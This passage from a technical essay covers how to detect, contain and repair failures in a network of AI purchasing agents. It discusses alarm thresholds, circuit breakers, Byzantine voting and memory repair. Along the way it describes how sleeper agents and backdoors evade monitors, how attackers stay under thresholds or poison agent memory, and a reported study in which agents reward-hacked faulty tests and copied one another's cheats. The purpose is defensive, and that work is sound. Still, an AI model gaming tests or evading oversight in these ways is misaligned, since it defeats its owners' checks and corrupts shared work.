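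If π is the share of messages that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, this share depends mainly on f. For example, if 0.1 percent of messages are malicious and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, perfect detection would raise the share only to 9.1 percent. To make half the alarms real, the owners would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent.

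*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about ordinary computer networks. In its example of a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day, a third of the alarms would be false even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson also cited studies of operators in power stations and factories suggesting that most people would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

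Published tests of agent monitors tend to understate the share of alarms that would be false in real use, because they contain too many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, 16 to 86 percent of the test cases were attacks or anomalies. When they assumed a more realistic 2 percent, a detector with a respectable ranking score of 0.879 produced 12 false alarms for each true one. The share of alarms that were real also depended on the harmless cases, from 11.7 percent if all of them were routine to 3.9 percent if all of them resembled attacks.

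If the purchasing network isolated an agent at every alarm, it would wrongly isolate agents 120 times a day, or five times for each of its 24 agents. If each isolation lasted an hour, an agent would be unavailable about a fifth of the time, and a company would have all six of its agents working for only about a quarter of the day. The isolations would soon halt purchasing, which the owners listed as an unacceptable loss. An attacker could also cause this halt deliberately by making uncompromised agents look suspicious.

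In practice, false alarms are also unevenly spread. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs that an agent is about to leak data. Of the calls it flagged, 24 percent were real leaks. If each call had an independent 5 percent chance of a flag, about 69 percent of episodes would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 59 percent, because flags clustered in the same episodes. Designers who want to halt whole episodes therefore need to set the threshold per episode. In the purchasing network, the false alarms would probably cluster on the contact agents, which read the strangest documents.

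### Matching the response to the evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* states the dilemma: acting on every signal is costly, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The way out is to let the strength of the response depend on the strength of the evidence. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C the cost of responding for nothing. Responding pays when

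p × H > (1 − p) × C

At p = 8.7 percent, H must be more than ten times C. Holding an $18,000 payment for ten minutes costs almost nothing, so a single alarm justifies it. Shutting down a planner for a day does not pass the test until more evidence has raised p. This gives an order of responses:

1. More checking. The system holds any payment that depends on the flagged message, while a detector of a different kind examines it. If that detector confirms 90 percent of the malicious messages and 5 percent of the harmless ones, about 10 true and 6 false alarms remain each day, and 63 percent are real.
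2. Fewer rights. In those 16 cases, the agent loses the right to contact outsiders and request payments, but continues to compare quotes. A person looks at the case.
3. Isolation. The system isolates the agent if the person confirms the alarm. If people wrongly confirm one harmless case in ten, each agent suffers a wrongful isolation about once in 40 days.

The extra check also dismisses some real attacks, so about 1.7 malicious messages a day escape detection, compared with 0.6 under the first detector alone. These calculations assume that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same AI model.

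In *PropGuard* (2026), an AI inspector extends the check beyond the agents that already look suspicious. It follows their links outwards, reads the neighbours' messages, memories and tool outputs, and adds any neighbours that the attacker may have influenced to the investigation. The system diagnoses individual agents only after this step.

The second stage can run automatically. In a design by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, a controller recalculates every agent's rights at each step. It keeps a count a of passed checks and a count b of failed ones, lets old results fade, and computes trust as a/(a + b). A failure counts ω times as much as a success, so trust falls faster than it rises. An agent that passes a share ρ of its checks settles at

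T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks has a trust of 0.75, and one that passes 30 percent has about 0.13.

The design targets sleeper agents, which cooperate until they have earned enough trust to do damage. It keeps five scores for each agent, including one for factual reliability and one for cooperative behaviour, and a low factual score pulls the others down. An agent therefore can't keep its rights by being agreeable while getting facts wrong. Nipu and colleagues support this with proofs and a numerical simulation, but did not test it on working AI agents. The proofs also assume that every score rests on an informative check. A sleeper that passes every check until it strikes would still have full rights when it does.

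### Oscillation

A defence that reacts to its own effects can keep switching on and off. Suppose company A closes its link to company B whenever alarms about B's messages pass a limit, and reopens it when the alarms stop. Closing the link blocks the messages, so the alarms stop and the link reopens, and then the alarms return.

Internet routers had this problem in the 1990s. Networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and a faulty line could make a route vanish and reappear many times an hour, burdening every router that received the updates. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a remedy that suits a system with several owners, because each network can apply it alone to the routes it accepts from its neighbours. Each disappearance adds to a route's penalty score, which halves over each fixed period. The router stops using the route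 when the score passes a high threshold and resumes only when it has dropped below a much lower one. The rule delays the return of a bad route but never its removal, and a maximum waiting time prevents endless exclusion.

According to the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, Cisco's routers by default added 1,000 points to a route's score each time the route disappeared, and the score decayed with a half-life of 15 minutes. The routers dropped a route when its score reached 2,000 and restored it when the score fell to 750, or after an hour at most. Company A could use these numbers for its link to B, counting only alarms that survive the second check. Three such alarms at five-minute intervals would bring the score to 2,424 and close the link for 25 minutes. If the link reopened at 2,000 instead of 750, it would be closed for only four minutes.

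Late signals cause a similar swing. Company A may learn only the next day how many of today's quotes were wrong. If it tightens its checks every hour until that figure improves, it will block nearly everything before it can see the effect of the first change, and then loosen too far. A cool-down period prevents this by making the system wait after each change until the signal has had time to respond before it makes another of the same kind. Emergency stops should be exempt.

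### Attackers who learn the threshold, and drifting baselines

An attacker who knows the rule can stay just below its limit. With a half-life of 15 minutes, sending one malicious message every 15 minutes pushes the score toward 2,000 but never above it. Villamizar and colleagues advise a half-life considerably longer than the pattern it should catch, and suggest separate settings for short bursts and for mild, persistent trouble. If company A adds a second score with a half-life of 24 hours and a limit of 10,000, the same attacker exceeds that limit with the eleventh message, after two and a half hours.

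Monitors that learn what is normal have another weakness. Axelsson noted that an attacker can train them to accept bad behaviour. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a day's requests for price data exceed the previous seven days' daily average by 10 percent. An attacker who increases the requests by 2 percent a day stays about 8 percent above that average and doubles the traffic in five weeks without triggering an alarm. To catch this, company A can keep a second baseline that changes only when a person approves the change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks do not keep behavioural baselines from one session to the next, so the owners would have to build this themselves.

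Legitimate changes also make baselines unreliable. To simulate a switch to new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one of their detectors knew, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 percent. Training it with some tool names missing kept the rate at 7 percent or below. Some of their simpler detectors also relied heavily on a feature of the records that an attacker controls. In tests by Ma and colleagues, one model judge's score differed by almost 0.38 depending on which AI model ran the agents. Company A should therefore recheck its thresholds on its own traffic whenever it changes a tool or a model.

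### What no monitor can be relied on to find

Better thresholds will not catch everything. Schroeder de Witt warns that some hidden coordination between agents looks harmless even to an observer who can read every message. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, are also hard to detect. According to the survey of threats, a backdoored agent behaves normally until a particular trigger occurs, and even then a monitor that does not know the trigger cannot tell the response from intended behaviour.

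A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a long period without them is no reason to relax the limits on money, permissions and data. The adaptation loop may tighten these limits and later restore them to their usual level, but it should not be able to loosen them further. At company A, an alarm may cut the daily payment cap from $40,000 to $5,000 within seconds, but only a person can raise it above $40,000.

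## Containing a failure that has begun

A program can lower company A's payment cap within seconds, and a spreading fault may require a response almost that fast. In the version of the purchasing network where all 24 agents read one another, the number of agents holding a false claim grows by a factor of 1.9 per round. If one agent holds it at first, about seven do after three rounds (1.9³ ≈ 6.9), or slightly fewer, because the claim sometimes reaches agents that already hold it. In the tests of the CASPIAN monitor, a turn took 13 to 30 seconds. If a round lasts 30 seconds, about seven agents hold the claim after a minute and a half, perhaps before any staff member has opened the alarm.

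Having fewer links slows the spread of a claim and leaves more time to contain it. In the owners' original network of 66 links, with contact agents that persuade twice as often as others, a claim takes between four and five rounds to double. Longer paths between companies also help. With the planner at the centre of each company, a claim that starts with one of A's workers must pass through A's planner and contact agent, so it needs at least three rounds to reach another company, compared with as few as one when every agent reads every other agent.

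### Five measures, in order of force

Each measure below works as a circuit breaker and needs four things settled in advance: what triggers it, who may order it, what it disrupts and when it ends. The settings given are examples for the purchasing network.

| Measure | Trigger | Who may order it | Side effect | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a link: A reads B's messages every ten minutes | An alarm that a second detector confirms | A program at company A | Genuine news arrives late | An hour without a confirmed alarm |
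| Hold risky actions: payments, changes to supplier records | A pending action relies on a flagged claim | The gateway of the paying company | Some invoices go out late | A buyer approves or refuses each action |
| Isolate an agent | A person confirms the alarm, or two agents hold the same confirmed false claim | A program for ten minutes, then a person at the owner | Other agents must take over its work | The agent passes the checks for readmission |
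| Split the network: close the six links between companies | The same false claim turns up at two companies | Each company, for its own links | Joint prices and warnings stop flowing | Each company has searched its notes and removed the claim |
| Stop everything | Money reaches an unapproved account, or the claim still spreads after the split | Each owner, for its own six agents | Staff must do all the purchasing | A person at each company restarts the agents, payments last |

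If a round lasts 30 seconds and A reads B's messages every ten minutes instead of every round, A sees a false claim once instead of twenty times in that period, which gives a person time to look.

A single alarm is too weak a reason to isolate an agent. If two agents make the same claim and it is confirmed to be false, the evidence is much stronger, and waiting for a person to decide could do more harm than losing ten minutes of work to isolation. Isolation should also not depend on the agent's cooperation, because the agent may misread a message asking it to stop. The owner's program instead cancels the agent's credentials and closes its network routes.

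If a fault has not yet left its company, a split confines it to that company's six agents but does not stop it from spreading among them. With shared notes, the six agents all read one another, so λ is 5 and the spread ratio is exactly 1. If the company also closes the notes and lets its agents talk only to the planner, the ratio falls to 0.45 and the fault should die out.

Stopping everything could halt purchasing, which the owners want to prevent. It is safe only if staff can order by hand before the day ends and if supplier contacts and open orders are stored outside the agents' systems.

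### The five-second pause of 2010

Stock exchanges have used graded measures like these for decades, and one of the shortest pauses on record came in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the future value of the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other traders became more active.

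The contract lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., less than 1 percent of the buy orders that had been waiting at the start of the day remained. At that moment, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a group of outside experts who advised the two regulators, concluded that the pause had worked because it gave buyers time to enter orders. The timing fits that explanation, but this was a single event, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause. The pause also did not undo what had already spread. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Closing A's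 link to B in the purchasing network would likewise leave the forged account number in B's notes.

The committee doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news caused the next crash. Many trading firms' programs had shut down automatically that day, and senior staff had to restart them by hand. The committee recommended considering a second, longer pause for cases where the short one failed to bring buyers back.

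The committee also saw the opposite problem in a rule that the exchanges had introduced in June 2010. If a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for at least five minutes. Single mistaken trades had triggered these halts, which continued even after buyers had returned. The committee preferred to start with a price band, within which trading continues. The restriction ends as soon as buyers reappear, and a full halt follows only if they stay away. Company A gets a similar effect by holding payments to changed accounts and letting the others through.

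The current US rules are also graded. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), market-wide falls of 7 and 13 percent each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent stops it for the rest of the day. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a milder rule for the last hour of the trading day, which pauses trading for two minutes when a contract moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour.

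A pause may help AI agents less than it helps a market. In 2010 new buyers arrived during the five-second pause, whereas agents that resume with the same notes will probably carry on as before. At the illustrative recovery rate of 0.25, only 24 percent of the agents that believed a false claim would still believe it after five silent rounds. At 0.02, the highest rate that Xie and colleagues fitted to their attacks, 90 percent would still believe it. So the pause has to include a correction. Before A's link to B reopens, a program should check every account number that arrived through it against the approved list.

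### Overloads and false claims need different cuts

Isolating an agent can spread a failure, because its work moves to other agents. *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (Motter, 2004) simulated this kind of cascade in networks of 5,000 nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanged traffic along the shortest route, and each node could carry 1.5 times its normal load. When the five busiest nodes failed, their traffic moved to other routes and overloaded the nodes there, which failed in turn. At the end, the largest connected group contained about 6 percent of the nodes.

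Motter then simulated a defence that removed the least busy nodes right after the first failure, before the overload could spread. Removing the best number of nodes kept about 60 percent of the network connected. These nodes, at the edge of the network, generate more traffic than they pass on for others, so removing them reduces the load on the rest. If the defence removes too few, the cascade continues, and if it removes too many, the removals cause most of the damage. Cutting links whose traffic had jumped far above normal also worked, and kept about six times as much of the network connected as having no defence.

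Suppose company A's three workers each run at 60 percent of capacity. If A isolates one, the other two rise to 90 percent. If it isolates two, the last has 180 percent of the work it can handle, so documents pile up or are read hastily. To avoid this, A could drop half the work, such as quotes for goods it will not need until next month, which would bring the last worker down to 90 percent.

Which nodes to remove depends on how the failure spreads. *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024) describes cascades in which a node fails once enough of its neighbours have failed. In these cascades, nodes with a moderate number of links spread failure the most, because a node with many links survives the loss of one neighbour and a node with few links has few neighbours to pass the failure to.

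Neither result applies to a false claim, because a false claim doesn't overload agents. Removing quiet agents at the edge would barely slow its spread, and A would do better to cut off agents that many others read, such as its contact agent. An automatic rule therefore has to distinguish overload from contagion. Growing queues and slow replies suggest overload, while the same account number appearing in one agent's output after another suggests contagion.

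### Rejected work still spreads

Other agents can still read an isolated agent's earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured the effect of such work in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis of each experiment fixed before it ran. The agents solved programming problems, each with one visible test that required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and report if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

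In most experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. About 80 percent of all agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and the results in this table are from that model. The rows come from several experiments, so they are not strictly comparable.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
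| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to containment. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Exposure may not explain all 59, because that experiment had no comparison group that saw an empty record. In other experiments, the cheating rate with no cheat in view ranged from zero to 44 percent. The 44 percent rate came from adding one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence also explains why cheating could begin without a planted example. In teams that started with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round.

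Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing what the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest. The share of cheats among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating also had other causes. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14 percent of agents to cheat, while none with an empty record did. The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

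Models differed greatly. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, an old model, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one vendor's agents are immune.

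Designers should remove rejected work from the shared record, because labeling it "rejected" is not enough. This is an inference, since Vaid did not test removal and names it as a question for future research, but removal takes little work. When A's buyer rejects the forged account number, a program can move the entry to a store that only people can read, so the evidence survives and no agent sees the number again. Better still, new entries can wait outside the shared notes until they pass a check. Vaid recommends a similar check for code, which would count as accepted only after passing tests that the agents cannot see.

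An agent's own conversation is also a record that can carry cheating into later work. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39 percent of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. If company A cleans its notes but leaves its workers' conversations running, those workers may still cheat on new problems.

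### Warnings and "vaccines"

Honest agents can slow the spread by warning others. In Vaid's networks, cheating after three rounds was 12 percent when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30 percent when they stayed silent. The details matter for anyone designing an alarm:

- Place. A warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a different experiment, an honest agent's note in the shared record, above its code, changed almost nothing (78 cheats against 81).
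- Timing. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82 percent did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.
- Number. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two.

Company A should therefore send its warning as a message before anyone records the false claim as fact, ideally from more than one agent. A captured company can also send false warnings, such as a claim that a supplier's genuine new account is a forgery. When A receives a warning from outside, it should hold the payment and check it, but never delete a record.

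An older idea is to prepare agents in advance. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied malicious instructions that spread between agents, and "vaccinated" the agents by planting false memories of having handled such instructions safely. Two versions of this vaccine and two versions of a general safety instruction reduced both the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but the agents tended to become worse at working together. The models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The method is easy to retest on a current model, and the test should include harmless but unusual requests, since an over-vaccinated agent may refuse them.

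The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of misaligned ideas spreading between agents is easy to mitigate at present. This is less alarming than Vaid's evidence on contagion, but both can be true, because an agent may gain nothing from adopting a misaligned idea, whereas copying a cheat helps it pass a test.

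### Who may isolate an agent when nobody is in charge

The owner of company A can isolate any of A's six agents and close A's end of any link without anyone else's permission. These two steps cover most emergencies, but not the capture of another company, B. If A stops listening to B and company C does not, B's claims can still reach A through C. The other three companies have to act together to shut B out, and they must decide to do so while B may be telling each of them something different. B's behavior is an example of a Byzantine fault, in which a participant may behave in any way, including lying selectively.

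With only three companies, agreement can be impossible. Suppose B tells A that a supplier's new account is genuine and tells C that it is forged. When A and C compare what B told them, C says that B called the account forged. A cannot tell whether B gave conflicting answers or C is misreporting what B said.

A fourth company settles it. D also passes on what B told it, so A now has three versions: the one it heard itself, and the reports from C and D. If B lied, then A, C and D all hold the same three versions, and a majority vote gives them the same answer. If B was honest and C is the liar, A's own version and D's report outvote C. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved the general rule in 1982. Without signatures, n participants can agree despite f Byzantine faults only if

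n ≥ 3f + 1

Four companies can therefore tolerate one liar, and two liars would require seven.

Digital signatures loosen this bound if messages arrive within a known time. If B signs its statements, A and C can compare the two contradictory messages and A can verify that C didn't invent one. The four companies should sign their messages for this reason alone. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, however, because if B tells everyone the same convincing lie, the honest companies will agree on it.

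### Voting when reviewers share a flaw

Before acting on an accusation, the companies might ask several AI reviewers to judge the evidence. Suppose five reviewers each make a mistake 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86 percent

Errors can also have a common cause. If something in the evidence exploits a flaw that all five reviewers share, and this makes them all wrong in 5 percent of cases, the chance of a wrong majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent. That is nearly seven times the 0.86 percent chance from independent errors alone. Adding reviewers hardly helps. With nine, the chance from independent errors would fall to 0.09 percent, but the total would still be about 5.1 percent.

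To reduce shared failures, the companies need reviewers that fail in different ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families, and notes that using different families is still unusual. In the purchasing network, A, B and C use one vendor and D uses another, so if A, B and C outvote D, their three votes may amount to only one independent opinion. A person who phones the supplier adds evidence that a flaw in a model can't affect.

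### A vote among language-model agents

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, adapted these ideas to agents that write and judge text. Earlier systems let one leader propose an answer for the others to vote on. A dishonest leader can waste a whole round, and a mediocre answer can win because enough voters find it good enough. Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

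1. Several worker agents answer the question separately.
2. Evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic.
3. The evaluators exchange signed scores, using a protocol that prevents anyone from sending different scores to different peers.
4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. The answer with the highest result wins.

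Using the median score limits a dishonest evaluator's influence. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 85 and 90 points and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average falls to 51, but the median is 80.

In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, a correct answer won when there were up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, the dishonest worker's answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. The planted answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, so honest evaluators could easily mark them down. A subtler lie would probably have won with fewer dishonest evaluators. Honest evaluators also made mistakes of their own, ranking one wrong answer above two correct ones.

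On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, against 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. The comparison favors the new method, because Jo did not run the older systems in full and assumed that their leaders' answers ranked a third or half of the way down the list. Reaching agreement took about 221 seconds, regardless of how many agents were dishonest. That is more than seven 30-second rounds, enough for a false claim to reach most of the agents in the fully connected network. Votes like this suit the decision to keep a company out, but they are too slow for the first minutes of a failure, when owners need measures that each can take alone.

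### Fake members and false accusations

All these bounds hold only if everyone knows who the participants are. If each agent has a vote, the purchasing network has 24 votes, and the 3f + 1 rule allows seven liars. The network can therefore tolerate the capture of company B, which has six agents. But if B registers 12 more agents, it controls 18 of 36 votes, and the rule allows only 11 liars. This is called a Sybil attack. Jo's system is also exposed to it, because it relies on an honest majority among workers and evaluators. Stronger cryptography does not help, because each fake agent can have a valid key. The four owners can prevent the attack by giving each company one vote, however many agents it runs, and by admitting new companies only through a contract that people sign.

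A liar can also try to get an honest company excluded. The dishonest evaluators in Jo's tests did something similar when they scored every honest answer zero. If one accusation were enough to exclude a company, B could remove its partners one at a time. But a company that was offline could prevent an attacker's exclusion if all three other companies had to vote for it. With at most one liar (f = 1), exclusion should require f + 1 = 2 accusers, because at least one of them is then honest.

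An honest accuser can still be wrong. A forger could send A and C the same faked evidence against D, and since A and C run on the same model, both might believe it. The four companies could therefore let two agents' votes exclude a company only until the end of the working day. A longer exclusion would require a person at each accusing company to examine the evidence and hear the accused company's side by phone.

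## Repairing the system and readmitting agents

A vote can shut out a captured company, and an owner can isolate an agent in seconds, but neither step removes a false account number from the notes or brings back money. Suppose company A still had broad payment rights when the forged price list arrived. The attacker has the $18,000, and A has isolated the worker that copied the number into the shared notes. Repair then takes eight steps:

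1. Preserve the evidence. A program copies the notes, the worker's conversation and the logs to a store that no agent can reach, because the later steps will alter the originals.
2. Revoke credentials. Isolation has already cancelled the worker's own credentials. The owner now replaces every other key that the worker could read, since an attacker may have copied them.
3. Find the last sound state. The price list arrived eleven days before the payment, so a backup from the day before the payment already contains the forgery. A needs the backup from the night before the price list arrived.
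4. Clean or rebuild the memory. If the notes gain 40 entries a day, restoring that backup costs A about 440 entries. A can check those entries and add the sound ones back, or keep the current notes and remove only what depends on the forgery.
5. Reverse what can be reversed. A corrects the supplier's record, cancels any pending payment to the false account and asks the bank to recall the transfer.
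6. Compensate for the rest. If the recall fails, A still owes the supplier $18,000. It must also warn B, C and D, whose notes it cannot edit.
7. Test. A fresh copy of the worker reads the forged price list again, mixed with ordinary documents and with no live tools.
8. Readmit by stages. At first a reviewer checks everything the worker produces. Later it may write to the notes, and only at the end may it change supplier records. A failure at any stage sends it back to the previous one.

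### Why a restart can restore the attack

Restarting an agent clears its current conversation but not its long-term memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of planting malicious content in agents' ordinary work, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, 84.2 percent of the attempts left the malicious content in memory. The agents then got a harmless task in a new session, with no further attack. In 59.6 percent of the poisoned cases, the agent recalled the planted content, followed it and caused the intended harm.

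In one of their examples, which would also fit the purchasing network, a supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure but not the date, and in mid-July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

Telling the agent that it was wrong does not fix this either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a relapse after such a correction. The bad rule is still in storage, so the agent follows it again the next time it retrieves the rule for a task.

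Agents that remove a bad memory often lose good ones too. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to tidy up their memories, the agents removed or neutralized the malicious content in 86.3 percent of the poisoned cases. Only 56.1 percent of cases were repaired cleanly, with every good memory kept as well. The request did not name the bad entry, so an operator who knows what to look for should do better. The results also depended on what the memory system was combined with. With A-MEM, clean repair succeeded in 93 percent of cases in the best combination and 21 percent in the worst, so company A would have to test its own set-up.

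### Tracing what a false memory has touched

Deleting the forged entry leaves everything that agents have since built on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair that follows these consequences:

1. While the agents work, the system records which memories, claims, plans and tool results each step used. These records form a graph.
2. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, a program marks everything that depends on it. A step that merely came later stays unmarked.
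3. The program spares a marked item if it also rests on a trusted source outside the marked set.
4. It deletes the faulty memory. It moves derived memories that still carry the false fact to a store for auditors, out of the agents' reach.
5. It reruns only the steps that the corrected answer needs.

In a test of 150 shopping, travel and customer support cases, this method gave a correct answer 85.3 percent of the time and lost no good memories. The best alternative, in which an AI model judged what to repair, reached 77.3 percent and made far more model calls. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6 percent of cases, against 12.1 percent for the alternative. Company A would probably accept a slower repair if the failure returned less often.

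The third step is risky for payments because it keeps any item that has one trusted source, even if that source supports only part of the item. The program would keep the whole order to pay $18,000 to the false account because a genuine invoice supports the amount, though not the account. A stricter rule would require separate support for each field.

The method also cannot undo anything outside the agents' records, and rerunning a step that has outside effects can cause new damage. If the program reruns a payment, the supplier may be paid twice. In the forged case a second payment is correct, since the supplier never received the first. The gateway should therefore refuse a second payment for the same invoice unless a person approves it.

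All of this requires the system to have recorded where each memory came from. Scanning the memory afterwards is a poor substitute. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of removing 30 false or malicious entries from a memory store. The score combined the share of bad entries removed, the share of good ones kept and resistance to the bad ones coming back, so that both doing nothing and wiping the store scored zero. A set of OWASP content scanners scored 0.036 out of 1. They look for attack wording and leaked secrets, so they miss false entries such as a plausible bank account number. Using records of origin worked best, though the test's designers also built the memory format that keeps those records.

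*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) takes another approach, weakly probing an agent's memories to expose the poisoned ones and then suppressing them. This cut the success of planted attacks by over 95 percent on one medical-records agent. Repair based on records is still an open problem, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

### Gray failures and MeshHeal

An agent's work can get worse even when no one has forged a document. Its provider may quietly switch it to a weaker model, or its memory may fill up with stale material. Engineers call this a gray failure when the drop in quality lasts but the agent still answers promptly and in the right format. A check that only tests whether the agent is running will miss it.

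Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MeshHeal*, built a repair system for such failures that needs no coordinator. Agents pass a task along, each doing the part it is suited to, and neighbours with the same skill review every contribution. A fast process protects the current task:

1. One neighbour scores the contribution from 0 to 1 in three separate calls. The median counts.
2. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores disagree strongly, the contribution goes to a committee of two. They score it, exchange explanations and score it again, and the system takes the average.
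3. If that average is also 0.40 or less, the two reviewers write corrections, and one of them merges these into a replacement. The low score stays on the original agent's record.

The disagreement rule rarely matters because it requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55. The standard deviation of three scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.577, so the rule catches little beyond cases such as 1, 1 and 0.

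A slow process decides what to do about the agent. For each kind of work, the system computes how far the agent's scores fall below those of its neighbours and averages its last eight shortfalls. It then computes

z = (x̄ − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

where x̄ is the agent's average shortfall, m is the median of its neighbours' average shortfalls, and p is their 25th percentile. The division allows for how much healthy agents vary. If m is 0 and p is −0.05, for example, the divisor is 0.10, and an agent with an average shortfall of 0.15 has a z of 1.5.

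After at least three comparable observations, a z of 1.2 or more moves an agent from "normal" to "watched". It keeps working, but the committee reviews everything it produces. Two consecutive values of 2 or more move it to "isolated", where it gets no ordinary work. Ten tasks later it becomes eligible for a recovery probe, a real piece of work that the committee checks. Once z falls below 2, the agent returns to "watched", and a later value below 1.2 returns it to "normal".

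Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this on reasoning, mathematics and general-knowledge questions with six agents. Halfway through, they switched two of the agents from a model with about 120 billion parameters to one with 1 billion.

| System | Correct answers after the switch | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and a vote) | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC (three teams that filter and refine) | 74.6% | 178,000 |
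| RAPS (routing by reputation) | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AutoGen (all work through one manager) | 42.4% | 15,000 |

AutoGen did so badly because its manager was one of the two weakened agents. In another test, agents weakened and recovered at different times, and MeshHeal's lead over Symphony shrank to 0.6 percentage points (81.2 against 80.6 percent). MeshHeal's clearer advantage is that it again used less than half as many tokens as Symphony.

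The second test also measured the repair. Detection delay, the number of tasks between an agent's decline and its isolation, averaged 8 for one agent and 12 for the other. Both agents met the closure condition in all five runs, meaning that each stayed isolated until it recovered. Reintegration, the return to normal work after recovery, took about 45 tasks. If company A handles 15 documents a day, a recovered worker would wait about three days to return to normal work.

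The system isolated every degraded agent in networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, where a third of the agents were degraded. In the largest network, accuracy was 81.4 percent with fewer than 1 percent of all possible links and 80.8 percent with all of them. However, these networks repeated the same six profiles, and the researchers made sure every agent was directly linked to a qualified reviewer.

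The decline was also easy to see, as reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. With a less drastic switch, to a 4-billion-parameter model, MeshHeal still found both degraded agents and isolated no healthy ones, while a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents.

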